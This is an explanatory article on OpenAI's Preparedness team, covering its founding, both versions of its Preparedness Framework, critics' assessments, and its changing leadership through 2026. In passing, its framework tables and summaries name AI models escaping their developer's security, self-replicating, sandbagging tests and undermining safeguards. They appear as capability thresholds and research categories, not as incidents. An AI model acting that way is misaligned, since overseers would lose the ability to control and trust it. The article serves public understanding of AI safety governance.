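# OpenAI's Preparedness team: its founding, its rules, its leaders and how it has been judged

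## What is the Preparedness team, and why did OpenAI create it?

The Preparedness team is a group at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that tests whether the company's most capable AI models could help cause a catastrophe and tries to forecast how their ability to do so will grow. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

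OpenAI announced the team on Thursday 26 October 2023, and Bloomberg Law reported it that day in *OpenAI Is Starting a New Team to Reduce Risk From Future AI* (2023). Some later accounts wrongly put the founding in December. Brady (2023), in *OpenAI unveils plan to mitigate AI risks*, called the team "newly established" on 19 December. The mistake arose because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's written rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs, is dated 18 December. Work may have begun well before October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats*, an extract from TechCrunch's report, cites a LinkedIn profile that says Madry joined OpenAI in May 2023 as "head of Preparedness". This is thin evidence that a team existed in May, because people do rewrite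 their LinkedIn titles afterwards.

### Frontier models, evaluations and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the most advanced one yet built. In its announcement, OpenAI defined the term more narrowly, as models that "will exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this meant the team would study systems that nobody had built yet, which helps explain why OpenAI asked it to forecast as well as test.

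The testing consists of capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, here in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking. OpenAI had arranged some before the team existed. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described testing GPT-4, then its most capable model, with the help of red-teamers, people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers chose questions relevant to someone seeking a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to give anyone a weapon, but that it could gather public, hard-to-find information and put it in terms a non-expert would understand. The company didn't report the number of questions or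 testers, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4 helped than of how much it helped. The test compared the model with what people can already do without it, a comparison that matters for everything the team did later.

OpenAI hired outside security experts to test GPT-4's hacking abilities. They found that it could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough for the model to take in at once, but that it was poor at building working attacks on them. It was also poor at drawing up lists of people to deceive, though it wrote convincing deceptive messages when given background on a target. A separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found in what OpenAI called preliminary experiments that they could not.

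In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had concluded from its evaluations that a new model, Astra, needed no step-by-step human direction to discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-protected systems and to work out attacks that used them. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the highest capability level in the Preparedness Framework, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards.

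The team's definition of catastrophe was vague at first. In his 9 December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) said the team was concerned not only with existential risk, meaning danger to the survival of humanity, but also with anything "merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you". OpenAI gave figures in the April 2025 version of the Framework, which covers harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

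### Why October 2023

The timing was partly political. In July 2023, OpenAI had joined other leading AI companies in making voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. The UK summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies and researchers, was only days away, and Carter's *ChatGPT Creator Forms Team to Tackle AI's “Catastrophic Risks”* listed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the expected guests. OpenAI had an obvious interest in bringing something new to the summit, and it published its progress on frontier safety as part of its contribution.

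OpenAI's procedures also had a gap. The company already ran a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. But the board focused on releases rather than earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given scale or capability at all. OpenAI wanted rules and oversight that covered all of development, and a dedicated team to do the research behind them.

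In the announcement, OpenAI posed three questions for this work. How dangerous are frontier systems when people misuse them, now and in the future? How can the company build a sound system for monitoring, evaluating, predicting and protecting against their dangerous capabilities? And if someone stole the weights of a frontier model, what could they do with them? Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they are in effect the model itself. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models on its own or its partner's computers and lets customers use them remotely, so it can watch for abuse and refuse service. A thief with a copy of the weights could misuse the model outside that control.

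OpenAI then named four areas for the team to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against:

- individualised persuasion, the ability of a model to deceive or influence a particular person
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, usually shortened to CBRN
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself going without human direction

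By December Madry was calling the last of these "model autonomy". The team was also to write and maintain a set of rules, which OpenAI first named a Risk-Informed Development Policy and soon renamed the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI avoided the common name "responsible scaling policy", explaining that a model's abilities can jump because of better algorithms, with little increase in scale, and that it wanted the rules to cover that too.

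### Madry and the division of labour

Madry was an academic for most of his career. MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way* reports that he enrolled at university in Wrocław hoping to program video games, but was drawn to the theory of algorithms instead. In his 2011 MIT doctorate, he solved several old problems about graphs, the mathematical networks of points and links. After joining the MIT faculty in 2015, he turned to machine learning, particularly adversarial examples. These are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but make a model give the wrong answer. Changing the colour of one pixel in a photograph can be enough. In 2018 his group published an influential method for making models more resistant to them. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), a biography that a committee of the US House of Representatives received in March 2023, lists him as director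 of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of MIT's AI Policy Forum.

He took leave from MIT to work at OpenAI. The company might have wanted him for this job because work on adversarial examples shows that a model can do well on ordinary tests and still fail when someone looks for its weaknesses. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, a republished Washington Post story, he was one of a small group of leaders who quit when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned with Altman five days later. He led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to other research.

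OpenAI already had two safety teams when it created Preparedness. In the December talk, Madry described safety as a spectrum, with Safety Systems at one end, dealing with people who exploit OpenAI's own products to do harm, and Superalignment at the other, concerned with AI systems that harm people of their own accord. Preparedness, he said, was left with "bad people doing bad things with AI", and how what such people can do changes over time.

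The slogan does not quite fit the team's own list. Autonomous replication went to Preparedness, though a model that copies itself and gathers resources is closer to an AI doing harm than to a person doing harm with one. The border with Safety Systems is also blurred, since a criminal who uses ChatGPT to plan an attack is both exploiting OpenAI's product and doing bad things with AI. The IBJ story instead sorts the teams by time. Safety Systems covered the problems of existing products, such as racist bias, Superalignment covered an imagined future in which AI far exceeds human intelligence, and Preparedness covered what lay between. That version is probably more useful, because it leaves Preparedness with the next few models, whose dangers are close enough to measure but not yet familiar.

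OpenAI told the summit that it planned to give Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, and that it aimed to solve that team's central problem within four years. It named no comparable budget or deadline for Preparedness.

### How the team was meant to work

On 6 December, Mądry gave the US Senate's AI Insight Forum three principles for the work (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). He expanded on them in his talk three days later.

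He wanted to measure risks rather than speculate about them. He thought elaborate scenarios were useful because they widen the range of risks a team looks for, but the team must then find out whether a given risk is real. He thought that saying a danger had not yet arrived required the most care and very good grounds, but he admitted that the field had little science to provide them.

He wanted to act early because if a company discovers a dangerous ability only after release, the harm may already have happened. Security also has to be in place before such abilities are discovered, since a model that turns out to be more capable than its makers realised is more worth stealing.

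Madry also wanted to weigh benefits together with risks, asking whether developing AI carefully does more good than not developing it. He offered no formula for that balance, and the principle allows a risky model to go ahead if its expected benefits are large enough.

In the talk Madry added one more principle, which he called paranoia. A team that carefully checks the obvious dangers can still miss an important one, so somebody must always be searching for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has yet thought to track. Part of OpenAI's answer was iterative deployment, the practice of carefully releasing successively stronger models and learning from what people do with them. Madry argued that no group of experts would foresee everything the public would try. He may well be right, but the method conflicts with his wish to act early, because it reveals some dangers only after the public has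 the model.

The Preparedness team's first two vacancies were for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. Madry told the Washington Post he was looking for people who ask themselves, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" By December the team was opening discussions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees nuclear technology.

Madry described a new internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which would make recommendations on safety and include members from the three safety teams, product and research. His team would report to it and to the company's leadership every month. A listener objected that a body made up only of OpenAI staff suffers from selection bias, given the kind of person who ends up working there, and asked about outside auditors. Madry said he disliked groupthink and agreed that people with similar experiences,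 however brilliant, fall into it. He did not offer outsiders a seat, replying that the group's purpose was to guide the company's internal decisions and that its members could draw on outside evidence. He added that OpenAI was also trying to build a community of outside testers and auditors, a field he called nascent.

Others doubted that OpenAI's leadership would listen to the team at all. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an OpenAI employee writing as leopold, urged readers to apply. One reader asked whether senior management would stop the company's research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, if the team concluded that it should. If not, the reader wrote, the team might amount to "safety-washing". Another reader thought it good in itself that the company paid people to study the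 effects of its technology, and saw little point in one company stopping while its rivals carried on. The first reader replied that a public halt by OpenAI would put the rivals under heavy pressure to follow, and later complained that nobody had answered the original question. The question matters because the team can only advise, and the post did not settle it, since it mostly offered enthusiasm for the team's staff.

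### The Preparedness Challenge

Alongside the announcement, OpenAI opened a public competition, partly to find dangers it had overlooked and partly to find recruits. It asked entrants to imagine they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to its transcription, speech, vision and image-generation models, and to describe the most unusual misuse that was still probable and potentially catastrophic. OpenAI offered each of the ten best entries $25,000 in credits for using its models through its programming interface (API).

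OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage, and later named nine of the ten winners. One winner worked out how AI might help set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. Others dealt with tampering with a patient's medical dosage, causing plane crashes through radio frequencies, and picking targets for blackmail and scams. OpenAI said the best entries included proofs of concept and showed what an attacker would gain over a method without AI, which is much the same comparison as in the GPT-4 tests.

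About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, including online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. That figure reflects what came to people's minds, and is little evidence of which danger is most likely or worst. Persuasion was also first on the list of risks that OpenAI had published alongside the competition, so most entrants in a search for overlooked dangers stressed one that the company had already identified. None of the nine published winning titles is plainly about political persuasion, as one would expect given that the judges gave marks for uniqueness. OpenAI nevertheless said that the competition had revealed new types of risk, and that it was running its own studies of AI's effect on persuasion.

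## What did the Preparedness Framework ask of the team, and what changed in 2025?

The 2023 beta version of the Preparedness Framework kept the four risk areas from OpenAI's October announcement, including persuasion. OpenAI called the beta a "living document" and admitted that its danger levels were speculative. The beta defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". Version 2, in 2025, kept the dollar figure but changed "many individuals" to thousands of people.

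### The beta's levels and limits

OpenAI divided each category into four levels: "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". "Low" meant that the danger was not yet a significant problem. For CBRN threats, for example, it meant a model no more useful than textbooks and search engines, which is the comparison OpenAI had already made with GPT-4. The other levels, in simplified form, were these:

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
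|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Speeds up skilled attackers on key tasks, for example more than twofold | Builds valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| CBRN | Helps experts make a known threat | Helps an expert invent a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training make a known one | Helps an expert invent a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all make a known one, or makes one itself when connected to laboratory equipment |
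| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Reliably chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-defined coding tasks on a small project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely on its own |

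The team had to place each model on this scale twice. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form it knew how to produce, including versions fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it would repeat the tests with safeguards in place. It would test before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Both scores went on a scorecard. The beta contained only a made-up example of one, with "X%" where the results would go.

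The scores fed into three rules:

- If a model reached "high" before mitigation in any category, OpenAI had to have strengthened its security against theft by then.
- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored "high" or below after mitigation, though work to make the model safer could continue.

A bad score in any one of the four categories was enough to trigger a rule. But OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible mitigation, so a model rated "high" without safeguards might still be released to some users.

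Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta had exceeded his expectations. He liked its tests at every doubling of computing power, because OpenAI's rival Anthropic had promised them only at every fourfold increase. But he thought the bar for "critical" was much too high, because a model that can talk almost anyone into anything, or break out of OpenAI's own security, is dangerous even if the company never releases it.

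Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the rule on development. He thought OpenAI should stop when more training might take a model to "critical", and that safeguards shouldn't count once it gets there, because nobody knows that the training itself is safe. OpenAI already applied the rule to models that it forecast would become "critical" as well as to those that already were, and in one of its example scenarios a forecast six months ahead is enough to halt training. But he was right that the rule let safeguards count, since training could resume once OpenAI had suitable ones, and a model could therefore still pass "critical" in raw ability.

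### The team's duties and who decided

Most of the practical work in the beta belonged to the Preparedness team. Its duties were to:

- design and run the evaluations, and keep the scorecard up to date
- collect evidence of how people were misusing models in practice
- look for unknown dangers, and argue for new categories when it found them
- check that the four levels still made sense as models improved
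- forecast changes in risk and give early warnings
- send a monthly report to the SAG, OpenAI's leadership and the board
- ask the SAG for a fast track if a severe risk developed quickly

The team also managed safety drills, in which staff would rehearse their response to an emergency. The SAG was to call for these at least once a year.

None of these duties gave the team power to stop a model. It reported its evidence to the SAG, whose chair passed a recommendation to the leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen). The leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair, in consultation with the board, and could decide without the SAG, which OpenAI said did not have the ability to "filibuster".

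This partly answers the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who had asked whether management would stop if the team said it should. Management could choose to stop, but the team could not force it to. On paper, the limits on release and development applied to everyone, but the leadership made the final decision on which level a model had reached.

Mowshowitz was glad that the board could now overrule a decision without having to fire the chief executive, as it had tried to do a month earlier. But he wanted the team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over a risky release and the power to call a halt in an emergency. He compared the arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not block it. The framework's text supports his criticism, since a decision to go ahead followed the same route as a decision to stop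 and was no harder to get. If anything, the text leaned towards going ahead, because OpenAI described a pause as the last resort and asked the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

### What version 2 changed

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. The company said its models had so far been safe to release because they were not capable enough to do severe harm. It expected this to change soon, which would make safeguards more important. It was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up.

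OpenAI now had five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. There had to be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm had to be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualified as Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

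Nuclear and radiological threats became a Research Category, meaning that OpenAI would study them without setting High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI said that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so it could not fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Autonomous replication moved to the same group, together with long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards.

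OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no part in carrying out the work. A model is now rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route without precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if, for example, it speeds up AI progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months.

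Version 2 made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. The beta's definition referred to unknown flaws in all software projects, and Mowshowitz had suggested changing "all" to a majority or even less. Version 2 requires such flaws only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The change mattered for Astra because OpenAI's finding covered many well-protected systems, which alone would not have met the beta's standard of "all".

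Models rated High in biology or cybersecurity need safeguards before release, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. Critical models also need safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those should be, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had. It also expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the Framework in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might be Critical.

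OpenAI now presents the evidence in two reports. Before releasing a model, it runs automated tests and sends the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as the old scorecard under a new name. The SAG either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or calls for stronger ones.

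The Safeguards Report replaced the post-mitigation score, which OpenAI now called a "flawed approach". In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety policies of AI companies, explained that a model with safeguards will usually refuse a dangerous question asked directly, and so score well, even though a determined user can get round the refusal. He considered the new structure clearly better. He also welcomed the attention to models that might cause harm on their own inside OpenAI, a danger the beta had covered in one sentence.

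His main complaint was that OpenAI never explained how safe is safe enough. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean any level of danger. The biology threshold is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether a model must help nearly all novices or one in ten thousand. OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but adds that the list is not a definitive checklist. Version 2 improves on the beta's poor methods for measuring models, but it lacks the beta's clear standard for them to meet.

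OpenAI also added a clause under which it may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. There are three conditions. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to show this. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of a careless rival, but he thought the clause was good because a company that has promised to announce weaker safeguards may find it easier to admit to them. The announcement is also the only condition that outsiders could easily check.

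Version 2 weakened two of the beta's checks, the drills and the outside audits. Mowshowitz had said that both would work if OpenAI meant them and would be easy to ignore if it did not. OpenAI "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. In the beta, OpenAI had promised independent outside audits of its evaluations. Now it will bring in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stein-Perlman called the new commitment weaker but more honest because, in his account, OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

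### The team's place in version 2

Version 2 does not name the Preparedness team, which was prominent in the beta. The closest reference is to "our team", which develops or adopts evaluations. Version 2 also drops the monthly report, and an unspecified "we" may ask for a fast track. The SAG oversees the Framework in partnership with "the safety organization leader".

The team still existed. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had described a preparedness team that identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities. Under the new wording, however, OpenAI could break up the team or give its work to others without changing or violating the Framework.

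The rest of the hierarchy stayed much the same. The leadership still makes every final decision, with or without the SAG, and is now also formally responsible for funding the work. Oversight moved from the full board to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can review decisions and demand reports, though the board can still reverse decisions. OpenAI also dropped two small protections, its promises to consult the board when appointing the SAG and to send the board documents without being asked.

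### A persuasive model under both versions

The beta includes an example in which a newly trained model reaches "high" in persuasion. The Preparedness team reports the new score with its evidence, and the SAG's chair accepts it. OpenAI then cannot release the model until safeguards bring the score down to "medium", and it must protect the model from thieves, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team draws up the safeguards with other teams, the SAG and the leadership agree to them, and the board does not object. The team keeps testing until development ends. Before release, an outside audit confirms the lower score, if OpenAI can find good auditors.

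Under version 2, the same model would trigger none of this, because persuasion is not a Tracked Category. It has no threshold to cross, so the SAG would have nothing to hold back. A small part of persuasion is still covered under long-range autonomy, which includes tricking people during something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI's stated reasons were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It would instead rely on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, along with limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. CyberScoop noted that these harms would no longer be part of initial safety testing.

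Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal of persuasion, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thought OpenAI was still responsible for addressing it. He also cited a recommendation, generated by OpenAI's own model o3, to bring persuasion back at least as a Research Category.

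Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. In the beta, OpenAI had described "critical" persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. It did not explain why it had stopped believing that this could do severe harm, or say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion most likely fails the last one, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. But Research Categories are meant for dangers that fail the criteria and might still contribute to severe harm, so OpenAI's reasons do little to explain why persuasion is not one of them.

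### How much version 2 promises

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), though he was happy overall that it had updated the Framework. He wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and that dropping a promise is better than leaving it in place and not following it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one. Stein-Perlman believed that OpenAI had never kept the promise.

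Adler's complaint about openness holds up, because the list of changes in version 2 presents the new approach to testing as "more detail" and does not mention that OpenAI had withdrawn anything. The change itself is easier to defend. OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and tries to match what an attacker could do with it. For models whose weights it plans to publish, OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do this, because anyone could then retrain them. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in 2025, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed its attempts to adapt the model for dangerous uses. The reasoning is weak on theft, because someone who steals the weights of an unpublished model could fine-tune it too.

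The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about a different criticism, that the company had cut its testing time from months to days. A spokesperson pointed to version 2 and said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The Framework sets no minimum time for testing, so it does not resolve the criticism.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They sorted the framework's wording by strength, according to whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and concluded that it demands nothing. They also found that it requests evaluations in only a few of 24 categories of AI risk, encourages the release of "medium" models, and allows the chief executive to override every safety recommendation.

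The last finding is correct about OpenAI's management, since the text lets the leadership reject the SAG's advice or act without it, but the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Coggins and colleagues doubted that it would, partly because they believed Altman co-led the SSC. They relied on an OpenAI announcement from May 2024, which is weak evidence of who ran the committee more than a year later.

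Their other findings are less persuasive. The beta already allowed the release of "medium" models, so removing the word changed little. Many of the 24 categories, such as unfair discrimination, are not sudden catastrophes of the kind the Framework addresses, and OpenAI tests for some of them elsewhere. Their standard for what counts as a demand is also very strict. They argue in part that the Framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any policy a company writes for itself.

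Since January 2026 the framework has had some legal force, because a California law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its safety report said this was the first release OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting harmfully of its own accord. OpenAI replied that version 2's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked.

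The text supports both sides. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity and doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, refers to long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman, a critic of OpenAI's policies, had called this point unclear in April 2025. That makes OpenAI's claim of ambiguity more believable, but it also means the company had ten months to fix the problem.

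The choice of reading may matter less than it seems. Version 2 lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, so on either reading it needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the SAG, had shown this. It has also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

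## Who has led the team, and does it still exist?

The Preparedness team has changed leaders repeatedly since 2023, and at one point it went about ten months without a permanent head.

| Period | Leader | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Its own team, alongside Safety Systems and Superalignment |
| July to November 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | Probably inside Safety Systems, which Weng ran |
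| November 2024 to about March 2025 | Candela | Inside Safety Systems by April 2025 at the latest |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No permanent head | Work spread over several teams, with the vacant post in Safety Systems |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Safety Systems, which OpenAI placed under a research executive in July |
| Since the end of July 2026 | No publicly named head | Disputed: separate leaders for each risk area report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain |

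### Madry's reassignment

In July 2024, OpenAI's leadership told staff that Madry would move to research on AI reasoning, a model's ability to work through a problem in steps. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story and used the word "removes" in its headline. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning* also reported that OpenAI had "removed" him, citing people familiar with the situation.

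OpenAI described the move differently. It told staff that Madry was taking on a "bigger role within the research organization", and it told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. Altman wrote on X that the change of leadership was part of "unifying our safety work". But a person who had seen the announcement to staff told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

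These accounts differ mainly in tone. Nobody disputes that Madry lost the Preparedness job, but whether he wanted to leave has not been reported. His new job may have mattered more than it seemed at the time, since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months later. That doesn't explain why the company needed its head of Preparedness for that job.

One anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that the reassignment was particularly alarming, because Madry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". This is probably too strong, because Weng also had a senior safety job, and she and Madry were both original members of the SSC, the board's safety committee, in May 2024. But the two leaders of Superalignment had resigned that same month, so few senior safety leaders were left.

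Less than a week after the decision, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, how it evaluated its progress on them, and how it identified and dealt with cybersecurity threats. They wanted answers by 13 August. CNBC and Obsolete both noted how close the dates were, but neither reported any connection between the letter and Madry's move.

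### The move into Safety Systems

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Candela and Weng took over from Madry. The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began managing the team's daily work. Patwardhan seems to be the "Tejal" whom leopold praised as an early member in the 2023 recruiting post.

Madry described Safety Systems and Preparedness as separate teams in December 2023, but a later OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, described Preparedness as a group within Safety Systems. A recruitment site took the advertisement down on 14 April 2025, so Preparedness had become part of Safety Systems by then. The change probably happened in July 2024, because the head of Safety Systems became joint head of Preparedness that month, just as Altman was talking about unifying safety work.

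Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. Candela stayed at Preparedness.

### Ten months without a head

On 14 April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing it and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". SiliconANGLE reported that he later led OpenAI's recruiting.

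OpenAI did not replace him straight away. The spokesperson said the company had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired it for about two months. The chair was to change every year to balance experience with fresh perspectives. Other teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

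This arrangement made it clear who chaired the committee, but much less clear who was in charge of the research. OpenAI did not list the SAG's members in version 2. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been hard to follow even from inside the company. "I could never really tell what we had promised", the employee said, nor whether OpenAI had kept its promises or who was working on them.

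OpenAI began looking for a new head in December. Its *Head of Preparedness* (2025), which one job site dates to 18 December, offered $555,000 a year plus equity and listed the post under Safety Systems. The new head would be the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could come about) and mitigations. The spokesperson had said in April that teams shared much the same tasks, so OpenAI seems to have since decided that the work needed one person in charge.

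The job had limits, however. The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and depend on other groups to put the Framework into practice. OpenAI wanted the head to ensure that test results informed launch decisions, but did not offer the head the power to make them. It also wanted someone who could deliver good work "on tight timelines".

Altman promoted the vacancy himself in a post on X, writing that models were "starting to present some real challenges" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted applicants who could help defenders use advanced hacking abilities while keeping those abilities from attackers, find a similar way to release biological capabilities, and give the company confidence in running systems that can improve themselves.

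Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, took the job in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models". Scandinaro wrote that AI could bring great benefits but carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was little time to prepare.

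### Safety merges with research

Five months later, OpenAI reorganised the safety teams again. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired in July 2026 that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

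Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He added in a statement to Wired that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Neither Chen nor Heidecke is reported to have said why Heidecke left. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Scandinaro was still in his post. But the merger put at least two managers, Jain and Glaese, between the safety teams and the chief research officer.

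Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios did not report whether she still chaired the SAG. If OpenAI had kept to one-year terms, a new chair would have taken over in early 2026, but the company does not appear to have named one.

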